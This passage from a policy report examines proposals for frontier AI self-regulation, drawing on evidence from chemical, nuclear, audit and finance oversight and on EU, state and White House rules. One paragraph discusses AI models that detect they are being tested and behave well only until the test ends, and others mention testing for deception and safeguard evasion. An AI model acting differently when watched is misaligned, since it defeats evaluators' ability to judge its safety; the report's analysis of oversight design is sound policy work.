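| MLCommons | Working groups of companies and academics | A benchmark with grades | It may get a low grade, or have no grade to show customers |
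| Coalition for Health AI | A board from health care and technology | Guidance and model cards | No direct penalty, but hospitals or accreditors could insist |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | National standards bodies | A standard for managing AI | It cannot get a certificate, or may lose one |

None of these bodies can block a release. Their grades and certificates affect a company only if someone with power over it acts on them, such as a customer who refuses to buy an uncertified product.

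### Hassabis's proposal

The head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a more powerful body in July 2026. He wanted the United States to create it on the model of FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a government regulator. It would work like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and decides which scores make a model "frontier-class".
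2. Developers of these models voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release.
3. Testers look for dangerous hacking and biological abilities, deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. They update the tests often, perhaps every quarter.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes a condition of deploying a frontier model in the United States.

Developers would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, so developers could not train their models to pass them.

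Hassabis proposed that the industry provide most of the money, since good testers and large-scale tests are expensive. To answer the objection that companies would be paying their own examiner, he proposed a board with a majority of independent members, as he told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). This would be a clear improvement on the Forum's board, provided the companies did not choose the independent members.

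The review period may be too short. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as at least 30 days, but Hassabis wrote "up to 30 days", so a company could submit a model two days before launch and still comply. SecureBio first received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release, and it was examining only biological risks.

A review just before launch would also come too late for some of the dangers in the summer's incidents, which arose while companies were still testing models internally. Hassabis does allow that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies if the danger were serious enough.

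The proposal quickly gained support. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, while Sam Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, saw merit in it. The companies had a practical reason to want clearer rules. In June the government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow.

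Others thought it was too weak. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency that had the power to block releases from the day it opened. Kahn quotes criticism from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but called for a precise plan to make it mandatory, and for independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

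Bengio's demand matters because Hassabis gives no date for the change. Somebody has to decide when the tests are reliable enough, and a company that expects to fail them can always find another flaw. The change would be harder to postpone if it had a fixed date, with an exception only if independent experts find the tests unsound.

### From a federal plan to a private one

Hassabis proposed a body under federal supervision. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that, within three days of his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. That plan then stalled, and Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

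In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were holding discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch a body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards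 Authority for Frontier AI.

李 gives the fullest account of what it might do:

- support tests by outsiders before a model's release
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- set qualifications for outside auditors and certify them

The companies had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. A US government centre already does some testing, but some members of the working group think it lacks the resources to do enough. A second set of tests would add little unless it used different methods that could catch what the first set missed.

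Certifying auditors could be the authority's most important power. An uncertified auditor would struggle to find clients, so whoever controls certification can keep out auditors who are incompetent or too strict. The founding companies would be the auditors' clients and might also fund the authority. They could reduce this conflict of interest by leaving certification decisions to people with no ties to any developer.

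The working group's choice of candidates shows how difficult this may be. According to 李, it has considered Beth Barnes, the head of METR, as a scientific adviser. Barnes knows the subject as well as almost anyone, but METR examines these companies' models and would presumably need a certificate, so she would have to stay out of decisions about METR and its competitors.

### What the authority could do to a company

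The authority's enforcement powers are still unknown. If Larch failed its tests in January and its developer launched it anyway, Hassabis's original plan would eventually make the launch illegal in the United States, which a private body can't do.

The authority would have three main alternatives. It could publish the result, which would embarrass the developer and might worry its customers. It could expel the company, though a member that no longer wanted to follow the rules might not mind. Or it could ask members to sign a contract when they join, agreeing to make a large payment if they release a model that failed its safety checks. The contract would give the authority the most power, but only over companies willing to sign it.

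Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that developers already have internal safety systems and now need independent standards and audits. He prefers this to a regulator under White House control. Keeping the government out would protect the tests from a president who wanted to punish a particular company, but nobody could then overrule the companies that founded an industry body if they weakened a test that their own models were about to fail.

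李 reports that one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the idea, on the grounds that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. The Forum's history gives this view some support. After three years and 24 documents on shared practice, three of its members now apparently want another body to make the practices more specific.

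### Smaller and open-weight developers

Rules written by large companies can keep smaller ones out, even when every rule has a safety purpose. Suppose the tests and paperwork for one model cost $5 million. That is 0.025% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 10% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails, but he wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them."

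Hassabis had already answered part of this objection. His plan exempts any model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and gives open-source developers seats on the board. Any organisation can become a "frontier lab" by building a good enough model, and he expects companies to see the label as prestigious.

The exemption would help most start-ups, but which companies qualify depends on the benchmarks. A benchmark of general ability could miss a small model that is dangerous only in biology, while a broad set of biology benchmarks could flag a harmless research tool. The body that picks the benchmarks therefore decides which companies must pay for the tests. Seats on the board would let open-source developers object to a bad choice but not necessarily prevent it.

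A standard that required developers to monitor their users would be easy for OpenAI to meet, because it can monitor its customers and switch off their accounts. A developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would automatically fail, because it cannot monitor anyone once it has published the weights. The requirement could be an unfair rule written by the developer's competitors, or it could reflect a real danger, since nobody can recall a downloaded model that turns out to help with weapons. A fairer standard would set a limit on the risk and let each developer show how its model stays below it. Some open-weight models would still fail, but their developers could examine and dispute the reason.

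According to 李, the authority's first round of assessments will probably not include Meta or many open-weight developers, though its standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Companies outside the authority would avoid the burden of assessment for now, but they would have no say in the first standards, which might be hard to change by the time they had to meet them.

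### Agreements between competitors

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

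Standard-setting can also violate antitrust law. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a code that many local governments adopted as law. The Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, was not immune from an antitrust claim merely because it had acted through a standards body. An AI company that helped write a test mainly to exclude a cheaper rival could face a similar claim.

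The Frontier Model Forum has dealt with this risk by keeping its sharing agreement narrow, restricting how members use what they learn, and adding legal safeguards. These limits may also help explain why its texts contain so few firm rules. Agreeing on how to measure a model's hacking ability is relatively safe, because each company still decides for itself what to sell. A promise among competitors not to release any model above a certain score looks more like an agreement to restrict supply. Lawyers would have good reason to remove such a promise from a draft, and a company that opposed it for other reasons could cite the legal risk.

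The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis mentions would be the riskiest agreement, because the largest companies in a market would be jointly delaying their products. Government supervision could reduce the legal risk, particularly if Congress gave the body explicit authority. Kahn notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission is the only federal agency with a clear legal power to delegate to self-regulatory organisations, which is one reason the White House considered putting the new body under it. A private authority would not have this protection. It could reduce its legal risk by publishing its criteria, admitting any company that met them and leaving launch decisions to its members, but giving up control over launches would remove most of its power to stop a dangerous release.

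### The plan in December 2026

None of the three companies appears to have announced the authority's launch by early December 2026. They may still meet the September timetable, which allowed for a start in early 2027. Membership, funding and penalties remained open in the September reports.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord, which is voluntary. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path towards self-regulation. The authority could help turn such promises into tests.

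It would also have competition. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) to help developers write best practice that could later become formal standards, but said it did not want to impose requirements. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes another organisation, Appia, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can use. With the Forum and the American standards committee also at work, a developer may soon have several sets of rules to choose from. It could pick the least demanding, unless its customers or a government insisted on a particular one.

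## Evidence from self-regulation in other industries

Demis Hassabis modelled his proposed AI body on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear utilities have also policed themselves, long enough for researchers to study what happened to pollution and accidents. Some arrangements seem to have done much more good than others, and the details of each arrangement explain much of the difference.

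### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Few people distinguished between chemical companies, so a careful firm could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

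Every member of the American association had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes set no limits on pollution. One required companies to keep reducing their waste but let each company choose the amount, so a firm could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

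King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They had data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They worked in four steps:

1. They added up each plant's releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by how dangerous each one was. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They estimated how much a plant of that size, making that kind of product, would normally release, and measured how far the real figure was above or below this.
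3. They combined the scores of each company's plants and calculated how much the company improved each year.
4. They compared members with non-members, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the company was.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The programme may therefore have done no harm, but none of their tests showed that it helped members.

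There are other ways to read these results. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme might also have prevented accidents, which the study did not measure. King and Lenox suggest that it may have helped non-members improve by drawing attention to them.

Still, a polluting company can gain by joining. Suppose that cleaning up costs $3 million, and that membership brings $1 million in goodwill whether the company cleans up or not. A company that joins and does nothing is $1 million better off. If inspectors would catch one such company in five, the penalty would have to exceed $15 million to make cleaning up cheaper, since a fifth of $15 million is $3 million. With no inspectors and no penalty, membership attracts companies that want to hide their pollution. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of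 environmental externalities*, calls this adverse selection, and distinguishes it from moral hazard, in which members make less effort once they have joined.

The Frontier Model Forum has no known penalty for ignoring its advice either. A customer who learns that Larch's developer belongs to such a body therefore learns very little about how well the developer tested Larch.

### What outside certification added

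The chemical association responded to criticism by changing the programme's leadership, creating a system for disciplining members and, from 2005, making outside certification compulsory. King credits the association for these changes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, and says later research found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced their toxic waste.

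Two studies of the certification rule are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect, but the results suggest that certification did not transform the programme.

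One likely reason is that a certifier can only apply the standard it is given. If a code sets no limit on emissions, a dirty plant with orderly records can pass. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness because it lets each AI company decide how much risk is acceptable.

Responsible Care remains compulsory for members of the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, and its *Measuring our progress to enhance our performance* confirms that they still need outside audits. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, this figure can't show whether the programme caused the fall. Toxic emissions from the whole American chemical industry fell by nearly half during the period King and Lenox studied, when the programme's members were improving no faster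 than other firms.

### Who pays the checker: a trial in Gujarat

Outside checks can also fail because the company hires the checker. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant originally chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

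Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups of about the same size. One group kept the old system, and the other got a new one:

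- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, from a common pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

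Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%, according to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more honestly under the new one. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This suggests that who pays an AI auditor matters even when the auditor has a good reputation.

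The plants' emissions also fell, by 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of plants within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. If it had never punished any plants, better audits might have improved the records without reducing pollution.

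The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Each change would probably have had less effect alone. For example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen if nobody repeated the measurements. In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who inspected whom.

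### Nuclear power: peers, insurers and a regulator

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to police itself and accept stricter regulation, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the companies' position well, since an accident at one could harm them all.

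As in the nuclear industry, an accident at one chemical company could harm the others, but this shared risk did not make Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, work. In the nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations added much stronger pressure on individual companies. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the institute's system in 2011 while considering whether oil companies should copy it.

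A team of about 20 inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant and a week or two on the report. They watched staff handle simulated emergencies and looked at training and management as well as equipment. The institute discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

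Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, the institute's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A plant with a 5 had to shut down, though no site had received that grade since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, the institute praised only the plants with a 1.

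This would have been embarrassing. Good grades also lower a site's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the company that the utilities jointly own and use to insure their plants. No utility had ever left the institute. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably put its cover at risk.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant, backs up the institute. In a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the institute says that if it learns of a breach of federal rules that the utility has not reported, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

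At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute found serious safety problems, but it took a government order to stop the reactor. From December 1984 the institute's inspectors reported problems that included employees asleep on the job. The institute sent letters, held meetings and carried out extra inspections, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut. When the owner submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by the institute condemned the plan, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

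American plants have become safer since the institute was created. They have far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and by 2011 the rate of collective radiation accidents was a sixth of what it had been in the 1980s, according to the oil spill commission. The institute's contribution is uncertain because federal regulation and engineering also changed. Every American nuclear utility joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry.

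The institute also keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly. This makes its work hard for outsiders to judge. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused it of inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

INPO may also find newer companies harder to influence. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place says that a number of new entrants are not members and that the institute has had little communication with some firms designing very small reactors. An accident at one of these companies would still damage the reputation of every established utility.

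### Finance: compulsory membership

US federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 firms and the 600,000 people who work for them. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and investigates complaints. It can fine or suspend a member, expel a firm, or bar an individual from working for any member, which in effect ends that person's career as a broker.

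The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) gets most of its money from the industry, but members of the public outnumber industry representatives on its board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that thinks a rival has used FINRA against it can therefore ask the government to overturn the penalty.

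Even so, FINRA has not reliably detected fraud. Bernard Madoff's brokerage had belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades when his fraud collapsed in December 2008. FINRA argued that the fraud took place in an advisory business outside its jurisdiction, and the SEC had missed it too. FINRA had less of an excuse with Allen Stanford, who sold fraudulent bank deposits through a member firm. Its own 2009 review found that staff had received credible warnings years earlier and missed opportunities to investigate. Critics also complain that FINRA's fines are too small to deter large firms and that it lets too many brokers with bad records keep working.

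Others think FINRA has too much power for a private organisation. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred it from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion could have destroyed the firm before any government official considered its case. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would probably face the same objection, so it would need to offer developers a quick appeal to a government official.

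Voluntary supervision has a worse record in finance. In 2004 the SEC started a programme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. According to the oil spill commission, banks such as Bear Stearns failed to recognise how badly a fall in house prices could hurt them. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### What the stronger arrangements had in common

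| Arrangement | Can a company stay out? | Who checks it | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1989–2004 | Yes, by leaving the trade association | The company itself | Mild pressure from other members |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | Yes, in the same way | An outside certifier | Discipline by the association |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | No | A randomly assigned auditor, whose readings others may repeat | A fine or closure by the regulator |
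| Nuclear institute | In theory, but it could lose its insurance | Inspectors and staff from other utilities | Higher premiums, or action by the regulator |
| FINRA | No, if it wants to stay in business | FINRA's own staff | A fine, suspension or expulsion |

In the bottom three rows, avoiding the checks is either illegal or very expensive. Responsible Care depended more on its members than they did on it, which may be why it was slow to threaten any of them with expulsion.

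The checkers in those three rows also do not lose a client when they give a bad report. The nuclear institute takes the industry's money, but it charges each utility by its number of sites and reactors, so a utility cannot pay less because it disliked its grade. The institute pays its inspectors salaries comparable with the industry's, which helps it recruit people who understand reactors. It also does not lobby. The oil spill commission thought this so important that it opposed letting the oil companies' trade association police them, as the association had a long record of fighting safety regulation.

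A bad result must also reach someone who can act on it. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in it. They cite Rees's view that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was the nuclear institute's "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Finally, somebody has to be able to show that a check was wrong. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney and compare the numbers. FINRA's failures suggest that compulsory membership and heavy penalties achieve little when examiners look at the wrong things.

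Only the Gujarat trial was an experiment, so the evidence for the other conditions comes from comparing a few industries that differ in many ways. The three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI could still apply these conditions. Without a new law, they could pay auditors from a common pool and let the authority assign them. Making membership compulsory would be much harder without the government, though insurers or large customers could make staying out expensive.

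### Why AI is a harder case

The oil spill commission doubted that oil companies could copy the nuclear institute exactly. American nuclear plants stood on fixed sites and used a few known designs, while oil companies kept moving to new places and adopting new technology. Oil companies also worried that visiting inspectors would learn their secrets. AI developers resemble oil companies in both respects, and their secrets may be more valuable.

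Borrowing engineers from other companies to carry out inspections is a particular problem when those companies compete. Rees noted that regulation had reduced competition between nuclear utilities, so they risked little by lending an engineer to another plant. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks examining an unreleased OpenAI model could bring back ideas worth billions of dollars. Anthropic would also have less reason to help a rival improve, because the rival's accident might bring Anthropic new customers instead of damaging the whole industry.

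Because there are few frontier developers, they can reach an agreement more easily than 1,500 companies can, and each knows that its behaviour affects the reputation of the rest. But a body with three large members would find it very hard to expel one, especially if that member paid a third of the budget, whereas FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms without much disruption to the market. Researchers would also struggle to tell whether such a body worked, because they could learn almost nothing from comparing three members with six non-members.

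AI models also change too fast to be inspected on the nuclear industry's schedule. A full inspection by the nuclear institute took five or six weeks, and plants could go two years between inspections. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and launched its replacement within about seven weeks. An AI inspectorate would have to keep staff inside the companies or automate many of its tests. Either way, it would have to decide which model changes were large enough to require a new inspection.

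The most serious difference is probably that AI testing has no settled measure of harm. Gujarat's auditors knew which pollutants to measure, how to measure them and what the legal limit was. Two competent teams testing Larch's hacking abilities could choose different challenges, give the model different tools and reach opposite conclusions, even if both were honest. A bonus for accuracy would be hard to design if nobody knew the right answer.

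Even in Gujarat, plant operators knew when the auditor was coming, and Duflo and colleagues note that they could switch on their pollution controls for the day. Repeating some measurements without warning made this less useful. An AI model that detects a test and behaves well until it ends creates a similar problem, but unannounced tests may not solve it, because the model may infer from the task itself that it is being tested. Testers could hide tests among the real work that the company's employees give the model before launch, though a sufficiently capable model might still tell them apart.

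## Laws, the White House accord and outside auditors

Gujarat's auditors helped reduce pollution because the state had a legal limit and could punish a plant that exceeded it. Lawmakers have set few such limits for AI models. They have mostly told developers to write their own safety rules, follow them, and report to a regulator or the public. Six American companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and two of them have started giving outside auditors closer access.

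### Four responsibilities in the EU's code

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must assess and reduce that risk. The Act doesn't specify how to divide up the work, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does in its chapter on safety and security. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

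| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives in charge of the risky work, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and keeping watch on them | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
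| Assurance | Telling the board or another independent body whether the process is adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with internal audit staff and, where appropriate, outside auditors |

This is close to the three lines of defence with a board committee above them. A small company can use a simpler version, such as giving oversight to a single director. Every company that signs must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. Without that commitment, a developer could appoint a chief risk officer with no budget or access to the model.

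None of the four responsibilities includes the power to veto a release. The code requires a company to decide that the systemic risk is acceptable before it goes ahead, but the company writes the criteria. OpenAI's chief executive could probably launch a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice without breaking this part of the code. The developer also has to give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by about the time it goes on sale, but it doesn't need the office's approval to launch.

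Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the code's original signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. An order to withdraw a model may worry companies more, although it does little about open weights that people have already downloaded. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to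 tell how firmly the Office will use them.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must publish a safety framework that describes the internal governance that makes sure staff follow it, how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how it uses outside evaluators. The law does not require any particular committee or officer, and a developer can comply without hiring an evaluator.

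California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Making developers follow their own frameworks is probably the law's most useful feature, since ignoring a hacking threshold, for example, used to risk embarrassment and is now also illegal in the state.

The developer can still change the framework before launching a model. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a significant change and the reasons for it. Larch's developer could raise its hacking threshold from eight hours to 16 on 1 March, launch the model on 15 March and publish the change and its reasons on 31 March. A better rule would make the company publish the change before it tests the next model.

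The fine is also small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. A developer that expects a launch to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars will not cancel it over that penalty alone, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could hurt it in other ways.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has opened registration for large frontier developers, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a report by the news site The Paypers. These companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days in most cases. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

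Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than to checking any particular model. A developer that launched a model every seven weeks could release seven between audits. The auditor could check afterwards whether staff had followed the rules for each launch, but someone else would have to do the checks before release. The audit also has the same weakness as Responsible Care's certification, because a developer whose framework lacks clear thresholds can follow it perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

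### Protection for staff who report dangers

Dave, the former ethics worker in Ali and colleagues' study, expected to have to act as a whistleblower without protection. SB 53 would help some people in that position. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, federal officials or a responsible manager that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, or that the company has broken the law.

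Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, that person does not receive it.

The protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who measures Larch's hacking skills would qualify, but an engineer who prepares its training data and notices something alarming might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This part of the law would not protect an employee who discovers that a hiring tool rejects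 qualified women.

New York's RAISE Act has no comparable section, so staff there depend on the state's general labour law. In the EU, the code commits signatories not to retaliate against workers who raise concerns with the authorities about systemic risk. The EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Even a well-protected employee cannot make managers act. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing. A quarterly report to directors might have brought the concerns to the board in time, but only if staff had used the formal channel and a director had pursued them.

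### What the White House accord commits companies to

The accord of 29 September 2026 is very short, with one page of text and another of signatures. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

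1. It runs "robust internal controls" that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both while it trains them and once they are in use. These cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. It will "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
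3. It will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls work.
4. It chooses an "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee all this, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. President Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text.

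Zuckerberg was the accord's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported this, and *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) gives a fuller account. The idea came from a conversation he had with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and sent a draft round before the lunch. Huang and government officials helped shape the text.

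The White House accord closely resembles the EU code that Meta had refused to sign. Both give a board committee top-level oversight, have an internal team check the controls and allow for outside auditors. Unlike the code, the accord doesn't specify which executive is responsible for the risk, and no regulator enforces it.

The accord would improve oversight at some companies because the outside auditor and the internal teams all report to an independent board committee, which would make it harder for the chief executive to keep bad news from the directors. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA's safety staff to be similarly independent of the shuttle programme. But none of the four layers mentions holding back a release. If the auditor told Larch's board that the model's safeguards did not work, the committee would have to make sure that the company fixed them, but the accord doesn't explicitly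 require the fix before launch.

### Deadlines for December and January

The accord had no timetable at first. Trump told reporters that a committee of about ten people would watch over the companies, and the government set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force began by telling developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility.

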